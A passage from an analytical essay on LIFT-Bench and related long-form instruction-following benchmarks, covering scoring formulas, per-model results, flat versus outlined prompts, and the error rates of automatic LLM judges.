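5. The software randomly picks some of the lowest-level sections, and then some of the suggestions for each.
6. A template writes the prompt. It contains the topic, the outline, an instruction to copy the headings exactly and a bulleted list of constraints for each section.

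Goldstein and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the opening of the prompt to sound more natural. The model sometimes followed the constraints itself, returning the request in capitals, or in German with emoji. They left this step out of the released benchmark.

The rule about headings deals with the bookshop example's problem of translated headings. In LIFT-Bench, a model that turns "History" into "Historia" has broken an explicit instruction, so marking it down is fair.

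### What the score counts

There are eight types of constraint besides the outline itself. Code checks the first four and a judge checks the rest:

| Type | Checked by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code | Write the text in Spanish |
| Letter case | Code | Write the text in uppercase |
| Emoji count | Code | Include at least one emoji |
| Keyword count | Code | Use "cards" three to six times |
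| Content | Judge | Discuss the place of *Dogs Playing Poker* in American pop culture |
| Table | Judge | Compare lymphatic and blood vessels |
| List | Judge | Name artists who made their own versions of *Dogs Playing Poker* |
| Code snippet | Judge | Compute reaction rates in Python |

The judge, Gemma 4 31B, rates the text from 1 to 5 on a single constraint, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as meeting it. Its ratings often differ from those of human markers, so small differences on judged constraints mean little.

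Each outlined task gets a score with two parts. Let $s$ be the share of structure checks that the response passes. These require the headings to match the outline and every lowest-level section to have at least one paragraph. Let $c$ be the share of all other constraints that it meets. Then

$$\text{score} = 0.1\,s + 0.9\,c$$

If a model follows the hockey outline perfectly but uses "puck" eight times, it meets four of the five other constraints and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If it copies the outline and writes a paragraph under every heading but meets none of the five other constraints, it scores 0.1. Flat tasks have no outline to copy, so their score is $c$.

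This is close to instruction-level accuracy, except that LIFT-Bench calculates the share for each task and then averages those shares. A task with 30 constraints therefore counts no more than one with five, unlike in IFHierBench.

### More constraints on the same outlines

The tasks come in ten sets, called splits in the paper. The "Sections" column gives the largest number of sections that can receive each kind of constraint, and the next two columns give the number of constraints per chosen section. The last column gives the average score of the 17 models that Goldstein and colleagues tested.

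| Split | Tasks | Sections | Verifiable | Judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few | 85 | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.86 |
| Short, some | 85 | 5 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 0.84 |
| Short, many | 85 | 7 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0.80 |
| Short, numerous | 85 | 7 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 0.75 |
| Long, few | 66 | 5 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.86 |
| Long, some | 66 | 7 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 0.84 |
| Long, many | 66 | 7 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0.81 |
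| Long, numerous | 66 | 7 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 0.75 |
| Flat, some | 90 | whole text | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0.67 |
| Flat, many | 90 | whole text | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0.68 |

The four short splits use the same outlines and draw on the same pool of suggested constraints, and so do the four long ones. Differences in topic therefore can't explain the drop from sparse to dense splits, which is 11 points for short outlines and 12 for long ones.

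Part of this fall comes from constraining more sections rather than putting more constraints on each. In the long outlines, the limit on constrained sections rises from five to seven between "few" and "some", then stays at seven. The average falls by about nine points from "some" to "numerous", so most of the decline happens when only the number of constraints per section changes.

LIFT-Bench's score, unlike prompt-level accuracy, doesn't fall just because a prompt has more constraints, so the lower scores on the denser splits must mean that models met a smaller share of them. Harada and colleagues saw the same decline when they added flat constraints to a fixed writing task. However, the denser splits also have a larger proportion of judged constraints, which would account for some of the difference if those are harder to meet.

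Here are the results by model, with the long outlines as the example of sparse and dense splits:

| Model | Outlined, average | Flat, average | Long, few | Long, numerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
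| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
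| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scores almost the same as the two newer Claude models on sparse outlines, but 17 or 18 points lower on dense ones. Kimi K3 drops only four points from sparse outlines to dense ones. If its structure was perfect, its score of 0.92 means it met about 91% of the other constraints, and at that rate it would still miss nearly three in a document with 30 of them.

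The type of constraint matters less for the strongest models, which Goldstein and colleagues describe as "largely indistinguishable" on this measure. Most of the variation comes from smaller models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) shows more clearly which types of constraint models fail as more are added. Vasileva tested 15 models with one to twelve constraints on a single short text, and checked all 36 types of constraint with code. Constraints on structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost twice as much of their original pass rate per added constraint as constraints on words. Models could include a required word almost regardless of what else the prompt contained, but struggled with anything they had to keep track of while writing. If the same holds for LIFT-Bench, the pass rate for using "puck" three to six times should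 fall more in a section with many constraints than the pass rate for including one emoji.

### The low scores on flat prompts

GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on outlined tasks and 0.71 on flat ones, even though flat tasks have far fewer constraints. A flat task has at most ten, while a task in the densest long split has up to 56 besides the outline. Sixteen of the 17 models do better with an outline. The exception is GPT-5 nano, which averages 0.59 with an outline and 0.71 without one. It scores poorly on dense prompts in general, falling to 0.47 in both of the densest splits.

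Goldstein and colleagues conclude that constraints on the whole text are the hardest kind, but other benchmarks suggest the opposite. Models did better on flat prompts than on nested ones in IFHierBench, and better on global constraints than on partial ones in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Either LIFT-Bench reveals an effect that those tests missed, or its flat tasks differ from its outlined ones in more than scope.

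LIFT-Bench's overall score gives the two flat splits as much weight as the eight outlined ones combined. On that score, Kimi K3 leads GPT-5.5 by six points, 0.90 to 0.84. If all ten splits had equal weight, the lead would be about two points.

The points for structure can't explain much of the gap. Rearranging the formula gives the share of other constraints that GPT-5.5 met on outlined tasks, assuming perfect structure:

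$$c = \frac{0.96 - 0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.956$$

If its structure was worse than perfect, $c$ must be even higher. Copying the outline therefore adds at most about half a point to GPT-5.5's average, out of a gap of 25 points. Copying can matter more for weak models. GPT-5.4 nano's 0.60 would fall to 0.56, below its flat average of 0.58, so its small advantage on outlined tasks may come entirely from copying headings.

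#### Equal numbers of constraints

To check whether the number of constraints could explain the lower scores on flat tasks, Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten or fewer constraints. They report that every model except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the flat tasks. This result probably covers only some of the 17 models, because GPT-5 nano scored higher on the sparser flat split than on any outlined split.

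The check makes the totals comparable but doesn't control for how many constraints apply to the same text. Ten constraints in an outlined task may be spread over four sections, with two or three on each, while in a flat task all ten apply to the same text and can interfere with each other.

The published results allow a better comparison, between the sparser flat split and "short, many". The flat split places one to three verifiable constraints and one to three judged ones on the whole text, and "short, many" places the same range on each chosen section. Short outlines average four lowest-level sections, so the limit of seven usually means that every section gets both kinds. The two splits therefore have about the same density.

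| Model | Short, many | Flat, some |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The gap remains, averaging 12 points across all 17 models, and only GPT-5 nano does better on the flat tasks. Putting several constraints on one piece of text can't be the main problem, because each section of the outlined tasks has just as many, and the model has to write several such sections in one response.

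The two flat splits also give no sign that crowding is what makes the flat tasks hard. In Vasileva's experiment, each extra constraint reduced the average pass rate to about 92% of what it had been. If LIFT-Bench's constraint counts are spread evenly over their ranges, a flat task has four constraints on average in the sparser split and six in the denser one. At Vasileva's rate, the average score would fall from 0.67 to about 0.57, but it rose slightly, to 0.68. The software may have run out of suggestions before reaching the higher limit, in which case the two splits differ less than they seem to.

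#### Contradictory constraints

Some flat tasks may be impossible to complete because the programs that suggest constraints work independently, and no later step checks whether the final set is consistent. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They allow at most one language per section, but one constraint could still forbid the word "goal" while another required an explanation of how goals are scored.

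Randomly chosen constraints often conflict. Vasileva's software, which tests every set before using it, rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints and 98% of sets of twelve. Many of those constraints fix the form of the text, such as its exact number of words or sentences, so LIFT-Bench's types probably conflict less often. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models become significantly less likely to meet a constraint when a conflicting one is added later.

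However, GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 on "short, many", which means it met about 98% of the constraints in sections as dense as the sparser flat tasks. At most about 2% of those constraints can have been impossible to meet because of contradictions, yet GPT-5.5 missed 29% in the flat split. Contradictions could explain the difference only if they were far more common in the flat tasks than in equally dense sections.

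That is possible, because the flat tasks come from a separate run of the software. The topics are mostly the same. Of 100 test topics, 85 produced a usable short outline and 90 a usable flat task, so at least 75 produced both. But the software wrote new constraints for the flat tasks, with no sections to base them on. A content requirement for a whole document on ice hockey may be broader than one for a section on equipment, and therefore harder to meet in full.

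#### Bullet points and running prose

An outlined prompt also lists the constraints for each section as bullet points, whereas a flat prompt runs them together in prose.

In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 400 prompts in each style. The models averaged 57% when the prompt listed its constraints and 52% when it wove them into the request, and 15 of them did better with a list. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, though the researchers did discard contradictory prompts. A five-point effect would account for less than half of LIFT-Bench's average gap and a fifth of GPT-5.5's.

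Wording can have much larger effects, though. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, kept the task and the checker the same and changed only the sentence that set an exact word count. These are the averages for nine models:

| Instruction | Responses with the right count |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
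| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The third sentence is clear, but it still lowered scores by 18 points. Exact word counts are unusually difficult, and LIFT-Bench doesn't use them. But negative wording also lowered scores for using a keyword exactly once, which is similar to what LIFT-Bench tests.

In a related test with eleven models, Zhan and colleagues found that their most disruptive wording reversed the order of 24% of model pairs. In LIFT-Bench, about a quarter of the pairs switch order between the outlined and flat averages. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows that a ranking change this large need not reflect a difference in scope.

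LIFT-Bench's software includes a template that presents flat constraints as a plain bulleted list, but Goldstein and colleagues did not use it for the released tasks. Running the same flat tasks in both styles would directly measure how much the style matters.

#### Checks on the whole response

The checker also covers different text in the two kinds of task. It checks only the relevant section in an outlined task, but the whole response in a flat one. If a flat task requires Spanish or capitals and the model opens with a friendly remark in ordinary English, that remark may be enough to fail the check. In an outlined task, the same remark would come before the first heading and affect no section. IFEval's loose check allows for this kind of opening.

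A rule that applies to every sentence is also harder to keep over a longer text. If a model has an independent 99% chance of following the rule in each sentence, it will follow it throughout 90% of ten-sentence sections but only 61% of fifty-sentence documents. This would be a real effect of scope, but it would apply to rules such as letter case and hardly to a request to include a table.

Results from the two GLM models suggest that habits picked up in training play a large part. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. Both average 0.86 on outlined tasks, but on flat tasks GLM-5.3 scores 0.60 and GLM-5.2 scores 0.78. Any inherent difficulty of a wide scope would not easily explain an 18-point drop on flat tasks alone. A change in how the model opens its responses, or in how it reads requirements embedded in prose, would better explain the drop,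 but the averages alone can't show which it was.

The low scores on the flat prompts are real, and neither density nor the points for structure can explain them, but they are weak evidence that global constraints are harder than localised ones. The outlined prompts give each section its own bulleted list and tell the model to copy the headings, so it is about as easy as possible to see what applies where. For someone writing a prompt, the value of this layout may be the more useful result. To isolate scope, researchers would need to apply a single section's constraints, word for word, to a whole response of the same length and present both versions in the same style.

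### Short documents by comparison

LIFT-Bench's "long" outlines are short compared with the documents in LongGenBench and VOLTBench. They average 11 headings, nine of them lowest-level sections, and the structure check requires only one paragraph in each of those nine, so a complete response could fit on two or three pages. LongGenBench's shortest documents have 52 entries, and VOLTBench's documents have up to 500 sections.

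Within this range, length makes almost no difference. Short outlines average four lowest-level sections and long ones about nine, yet the average scores at each density are within a point or so of each other. The comparison is slightly uneven because the constraints in a long outline usually leave a couple of sections free. The software also failed to produce a usable long outline for a third of the test topics, so the long splits may favour topics that are easier to outline. Both lengths are short enough for current models to write in full, and the scores don't measure how well models follow instructions in a document with fifty sections.

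The strongest models have little left to gain on the outlined tasks. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 score 0.95 or more on six of the eight outlined splits, and above 0.90 even on the densest. Newer models may do better, but none has a published LIFT-Bench score as of early December 2026. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use, but that model isn't among the 17 models on LIFT-Bench.

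## Whether an automatic judge should read the section or the whole document

Code can't reliably assess a theme or a required explanation, so a test of either needs a judge. The test's designers have to decide how much of the document the judge reads.

LongGenBench's judge reads the text for one floor or week at a time. LongEval's judge reads single sections for some scores and the whole text for others. Goldstein and colleagues tested the two approaches directly by comparing judges' verdicts with human labels.

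### The experiment

They sampled 305 pairs from LIFT-Bench, each made up of a judged constraint and a model's response. Human annotators read the part of the response that the constraint applied to and labelled the pair valid if that part met the constraint. They found 227 valid pairs and 78 invalid ones. The judges then assessed the same pairs in two set-ups:

- **Whole document:** the judge receives the original prompt with all its constraints, the complete response and the one constraint to check.
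- **Section only:** the judge receives the constraint and only the text it applies to, which is a section or a single table, list or code snippet within one. A short invented request to write that section of a document on the topic replaces the original prompt.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time. Goldstein and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*. For one class, such as the invalid pairs, F1 combines the share of them that the judge found with the share of its "invalid" verdicts that were right:

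$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct verdicts for the class}}{2 \times \text{correct verdicts for the class} + \text{all wrong verdicts}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the 78 invalid pairs as a group count as much as the 227 valid ones. When Gemma 4 31B read only the section, it correctly accepted 221 valid pairs, correctly rejected 33 invalid ones and made 51 mistakes. Its F1 scores were 442/493 = 0.897 for the valid class and 66/117 = 0.564 for the invalid class, an average of 0.730. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.43.

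| Judge | Text | Invalid pairs accepted | Valid pairs rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 68 of 78 (87%) | 3 of 227 (1%) | 0.541 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Section only | 45 of 78 (58%) | 6 of 227 (3%) | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Whole document | 74 of 78 (95%) | 22 of 227 (10%) | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Section only | 29 of 78 (37%) | 96 of 227 (42%) | 0.558 |
| Qwen3 32B | Section only | 30 of 78 (38%) | 72 of 227 (32%) | 0.619 |
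| Qwen3 8B | Section only | 50 of 78 (64%) | 39 of 227 (17%) | 0.597 |

Gemma clearly did better when it read only the section. It caught 33 of the 78 invalid texts, compared with 10 when it read the whole document, and wrongly rejected only three more valid ones. But it still accepted more than half of the invalid texts, and it is the judge that produced the published LIFT-Bench scores.

The result for Qwen2.5 is less clear. When given whole documents, it accepted 95% of the invalid texts and 90% of the valid ones, so its verdicts barely depended on whether a text met the constraint. When given only the section, it could tell the two apart to some extent, but it rejected 42% of the valid texts, and its correct verdicts fell from 209 to 180. Macro-F1 still rose because it gives the small invalid class half the weight.

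Goldstein and colleagues write that every judge that read only the section beat every judge that read the whole document. That is true on macro-F1, but the narrowest margin is 0.558 to 0.541, and in that comparison the section-only judge gave fewer correct verdicts, 180 to 234. The solid finding is that the only two models tested in both set-ups were better at telling valid from invalid texts when they read just the section.

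The error rates also depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. They balanced the sample partly by the verdicts of their original judge, Qwen2.5 in the section-only set-up, so it contains 160 texts that Qwen2.5 accepted and 145 that it rejected. If Qwen2.5 accepts 80% of texts in normal use, the sample has far too many rejections. Reweighting the counts to 80% lowers its wrongful rejection rate from 42% to about 17% and raises its wrongful acceptance rate from 37% to about 68%. Gemma may accept even more than 58% of invalid texts in the benchmark as a whole, because the sample probably has too many that are easy to catch, since Qwen2.5 had already rejected them.

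### What the errors do to published scores

Let $\pi$ be the true share of judged constraints that a model meets, $a$ the share of valid texts that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of invalid texts that it accepts. The judge then reports

$$\text{reported share} = a\pi + b(1-\pi) = b + (a-b)\,\pi$$

Even a model that never met a constraint would score $b$, and any difference between two models shrinks by a factor of $a-b$. With the error rates from the experiment, the judges would report these scores:

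| True share met | Gemma, whole document | Gemma, section only | Qwen2.5, whole document | Qwen2.5, section only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 78% | 93% | 47% |
| 70% | 95% | 85% | 92% | 52% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% | 91% | 56% |

If Gemma judged whole documents, a poor model and a good one would score five points apart instead of 40. If Qwen2.5 did, the good model would score slightly lower than the poor one, although that reversal could be due to chance. Gemma's scores are more accurate when it reads only the section, but they are still too high, especially for weak models, which produce more invalid texts for the judge to accept. LIFT-Bench therefore probably understates the gap between strong and weak models on judged constraints.

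*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for this bias. Solving the equation above for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{reported share} - b}{a - b}$$

If Gemma marks 90% of a model's judged constraints as met, the corrected figure is about 81%. But the estimate of $b$ comes from only 78 invalid texts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which moves the corrected figure from 86% down to 75%. Readers can't apply the correction to LIFT-Bench's published averages, because these combine judged constraints with ones that code checks.

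The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model's texts. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the rates differ. A judge accepts 90% of valid outputs and 5% of invalid ones, and a new version of a system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's valid outputs, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style, the reported pass rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

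Small gains are even harder to detect with Gemma's error rates, which would make a true two-point gain, from 88% to 90%, appear as 0.8 points. That difference would disappear if Gemma wrongly rejected one more of every hundred valid texts from the better model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to report the judge's error rates and to justify using the same rates for several models. It also warns that even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. This risk applies to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, which are one point apart on LIFT-Bench's outlined tasks.

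On flat tasks, the judge has to read the whole response. If longer texts make a judge more lenient, the scores on these tasks are too high, so this error doesn't explain why they are low.

### Why the judges accepted so much

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that when a judge reads a long document, its errors come mainly from failing to find the relevant passage rather than from misjudging it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, for several reasons.

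A judge that couldn't find a required explanation would probably reject the response, yet the whole-document judges accepted nearly everything. They may have found something suitable in the wrong section, which would be a false pass. The wording of the constraints could encourage this. In LIFT-Bench's prompts, constraints begin with phrases such as "The text should", and only the line above the list names the section. If the judge's question repeats such a constraint by itself, the judge could easily take "the text" to mean the whole document. In that case, clearer wording might fix the problem.

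The two set-ups also give the judge different requests. The whole-document judge receives every constraint in the original prompt, while the section-only judge receives an invented request with none of them. The extra constraints could distract the whole-document judge, or lead it to rate the response's overall compliance instead of the one constraint in question.

Qwen2.5's wrongful rejections are a further problem for the explanation. They rose from 22 to 96 when it was given the passage, which should not have happened if its only difficulty had been finding the passage. Something also made it stricter. One possible cause is the pass mark of 4 out of 5, which nobody had calibrated against human labels. A pass mark of 3 might suit Qwen2.5 better, and a pass mark of 5 might make Gemma less lenient. Goldstein and colleagues suggest calibration as an easy first step, though they expect more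 from training a judge for the task. Giving the judge the surrounding section instead of just the table or list changed macro-F1 by at most a point, as did adding a description of the rating scale.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *Long-form RewardBench*, that errors are harder for judges to find in long texts. They tested *reward models*, which rate responses so that developers can train other models on the ratings. They took responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two versions of each, one with false or harmful statements inserted and one with harmless statements in the same places. GPT-4o was fairly good at picking the better version at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but generally got worse as the responses grew. It also missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. Since the type of error stayed the same, the judge's difficulty must have come from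 finding it. But LIFT-Bench's documents are probably near the short end of that range, where GPT-4o did fairly well, so length alone may not account for Gemma's 87%.

### Keeping the document but pointing to the section

A judge could also read the whole document with one section marked for assessment. Goldstein and colleagues did not try this, but Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, did something similar with translations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of translation errors averaged about 300 tokens when it checked whole documents, compared with a combined total of about 1,000 when it checked the same documents in short segments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked translation systems less accurately when they judged longer texts.

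Domhan and Zhu then gave the judge the full source and translation but asked it to assess one sentence at a time. This largely removed the effect of length, especially for GPT-4o. Seeing the rest of the document apparently does little harm if the judge knows which part to assess. The result may not carry over fully to LIFT-Bench. Part of the length effect could come from models avoiding long lists of errors, whereas a rating for one constraint is always short.

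Running this set-up on LIFT's 305 pairs, with the same request each time, would show how much of Gemma's improvement comes from removing text and how much from pointing to the right place. The set-up would cost more than the section-only one because, in a document with nine equal sections, the judge would read nine times as much text for every constraint. Providers can reduce this cost by processing the repeated text once and reusing the result.

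The extra context matters because some faults only show up across sections. Suppose the bookshop report's Summary says customers came back because of the new café, but its Sales section says the café never opened. If each section met its own constraints, a judge that read them separately would pass both. It would also pass a section that repeats the previous one almost word for word. LongEval's scores for redundancy and consistency are meant to catch such faults.

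A judge that sees the full document with one section marked might still miss repetition and contradictions between sections. Domhan and Zhu did not test whether their judges noticed inconsistencies across a document, and their method can't penalise a sentence that the translator left out, because there is no sentence to mark. Comparing every pair of sections would be thorough, but it takes 36 comparisons for nine sections and 4,950 for a hundred. A practical test would check each section against its own instructions and separately check the whole document for repetition and contradictions. The second check would be less reliable, so it should have its own score.

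### LongWeave: telling the judge exactly what to find

Asking more exact questions also helps a judge. In *LongWeave*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this by creating the source material, the constraints and the answers together. For the biography task, a program invents a person and a network of facts, such as the year in which the person published a book, and turns each fact into a plain sentence. The model under test receives the facts and has to include them all in a biography. The judge reads the entire biography with a numbered list of the sentences and marks each one true or false. Finding a specific fact is much easier than deciding whether a text discusses a subject well enough.

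Xiao and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having six models mark texts by Llama 3.1 8B. These are the resulting scores out of 100:

| Judge | Biography | Sales report | News article | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 51.6 |
| o3-mini | 59.9 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.7 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 46.8 |
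| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.0 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.9 | 21.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

On biographies, all six judges gave scores within three points of one another, even though they read whole documents. On news articles, which must follow Associated Press style rules, the highest score was almost three times the lowest. Some of those rules, such as avoiding complex sentences, are vague. In code repair, the judge only decides whether the reply is a relevant and complete piece of code, yet the two smallest judges seem to have rejected nearly everything. Xiao and colleagues describe the larger judges as stable because their total scores barely differ, but the totals don't show the disagreement about news articles.

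The judges' close agreement on biographies doesn't prove that they are right, because the test compares them with one another and not with people. They could all be too lenient.

LongWeave has seven tasks, with target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Of the 23 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average score of 54.6. Its score fell from 63.9 at the shortest length to 42.3 at the longest, though the longer versions also require more material, such as facts.

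Most of these tasks don't test localised instructions. A fact can go anywhere in the biography, so it is correct to check the whole document. The exception is a task where the model must write a long dictionary of made-up entries and put a given entry at a given position. Code checks the result, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 60.1. A benchmark that used exact sentences to test localised instructions would have to assign each fact to a section and search for it only there.

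### MemoryRewardBench: choosing between two long outputs

In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) reuse existing benchmarks to test the judges themselves. The judge has to pick the better output in each of 2,400 pairs. In 800 of the pairs, the outputs are long texts based on LongGenBench, LongEval and LongProc, a benchmark of step-by-step tasks such as planning a route.

For the pairs from LongGenBench and LongEval, a model writes the better output part by part, and a second model checks each part against the constraints. The worse output comes from instructions with a constraint changed or removed. In one pair, a restaurant menu must feature an autumn harvest festival in weeks 15 and 16. For week 15, the better menu has roasted squash and root vegetables, and the worse one has lamb kofta and grilled salmon.

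Random guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for some of the 13 judges on the long texts:

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B could score below 50% because an answer in an unreadable format counts as wrong. Qwen2.5 72B did little better than guessing, yet it is LongWeave's main judge and agreed closely with the other judges on biographies. The two tests are very different, but the results suggest that a judge can find an exact fact adequately and still be poor at assessing a long text against many constraints.

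The order of the two outputs also affected which one the judges chose. When Tang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each scored only about 42% for consistency on the long texts.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues varied how many of the constraints the judge's instructions contained. Accuracy rose at first, peaked at about a quarter of the constraints, and then levelled off or fell. This makes it more important that the whole-document judge in LIFT's experiment received every constraint as well as the longer text.

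Claude Opus 4.5's 87% shows that a strong judge can often tell which of two long outputs follows its instructions better, but not how often the same judge would wrongly accept a single section. Choosing between two texts is also easier than rating one, because the missing festival is easier to notice next to a menu that includes it. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the best of several responses 61% of the time when it compared them directly, but only 41% when it rated each one separately, partly because it often gave several the same rating. A test of localised instructions needs a separate verdict on each section, because a preference between documents doesn't show which sections met their constraints.

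## Why instructions for later sections fail

A separate verdict on each section shows which instructions a model missed, but not why. Suppose a model writes a 100-chapter novel and leaves a required keyword out of chapter 90. There are three plausible causes:

- *Length of the output:* the novel is so long that the model never reaches chapter 90, or does worse by the time it gets there.
- *Number of instructions:* the prompt has so many constraints that the model misses some of them, wherever they fall.
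- *Loss of attention:* by chapter 90, the model hardly draws on the part of the prompt that contains the instruction.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The length of the output and the number of instructions are features of the task, and either might cause failures by weakening attention, which is a process inside the model.

### Length and number rise together in VOLTBench

VOLTBench's curves seem to blame length, since no model got more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections right in a 500-section document. But the longer documents also have more constrained sections. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* states only the last pairing below, and the others come from matching its remaining figures in order:

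| Sections | Constrained sections | Share | Constraints, at three per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 60 |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 120 |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 300 |

If this pairing is right, document length and the number of instructions both grow a hundredfold from the first row to the last, at almost the same rate. The curves would look the same whether models did worse with long documents or with long lists of instructions. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep ten constrained sections while the document grows from 50 sections to 500, then keep the document at 100 sections while the number of constrained sections grows.

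In the plain stories, which have no localised instructions, Qwen2.5 7B wrote about 43 sections and 1,367 words when asked for 50 sections, but only about ten sections and 445 words when asked for 100. The amount of text already written can't be what stopped it in the longer task, because it wrote about three times as many words in the shorter one. The size of the request must have affected the output from early on.

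The kind of content matters too. In a second comparison, of a diary and a list of mathematical formulas, the same model averaged 79 of 100 sections. He, Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the formulas, but the average of 88 words per section fits a diary better than a list of formulas.

LongGenBench also suggests that asking for longer output mainly causes models to leave out sections. Its prompts contain seven instructions at both target lengths, and the longer target lowered completion but not STIC-1. However, early stopping makes that comparison inconclusive.

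### Constraints elsewhere in the document

LIFT-Bench's documents are short enough for current models to finish, so they are better suited to studying the effect of the number of instructions. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints but came from documents whose other sections had different numbers of constraints.

They numbered the four density levels from 0 ("few") to 3 ("numerous") and fitted a straight line to the section scores. They did this separately for each number of constraints that a section can have, then averaged the slopes. The result estimates how much a section's score changes with each step up in density when its own number of constraints stays the same. These are the results for eight of the 14 models, in percentage points:

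| Model | Average | Long outlines | Short outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5 | −4.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | −4.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

With each step up in constraint density, GPT-5.5 loses 1.5 points and GPT-5 nano loses 5.5. If constraint counts are spread evenly over their ranges, a long outline has about 15 constraints at the lowest density and 35 at the highest, so each step adds about seven. GPT-5.5 would then lose about a quarter of a point in each section for every constraint added elsewhere.

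Over three steps, this effect would account for about five of the seven points GPT-5.5 loses between the sparsest and densest long outlines, and about 12 of the 20 points GPT-5 nano loses. So most of the decline would come from constraints on other sections rather than from a section's own constraints. This comparison is rough because the overall scores also include points for structure.

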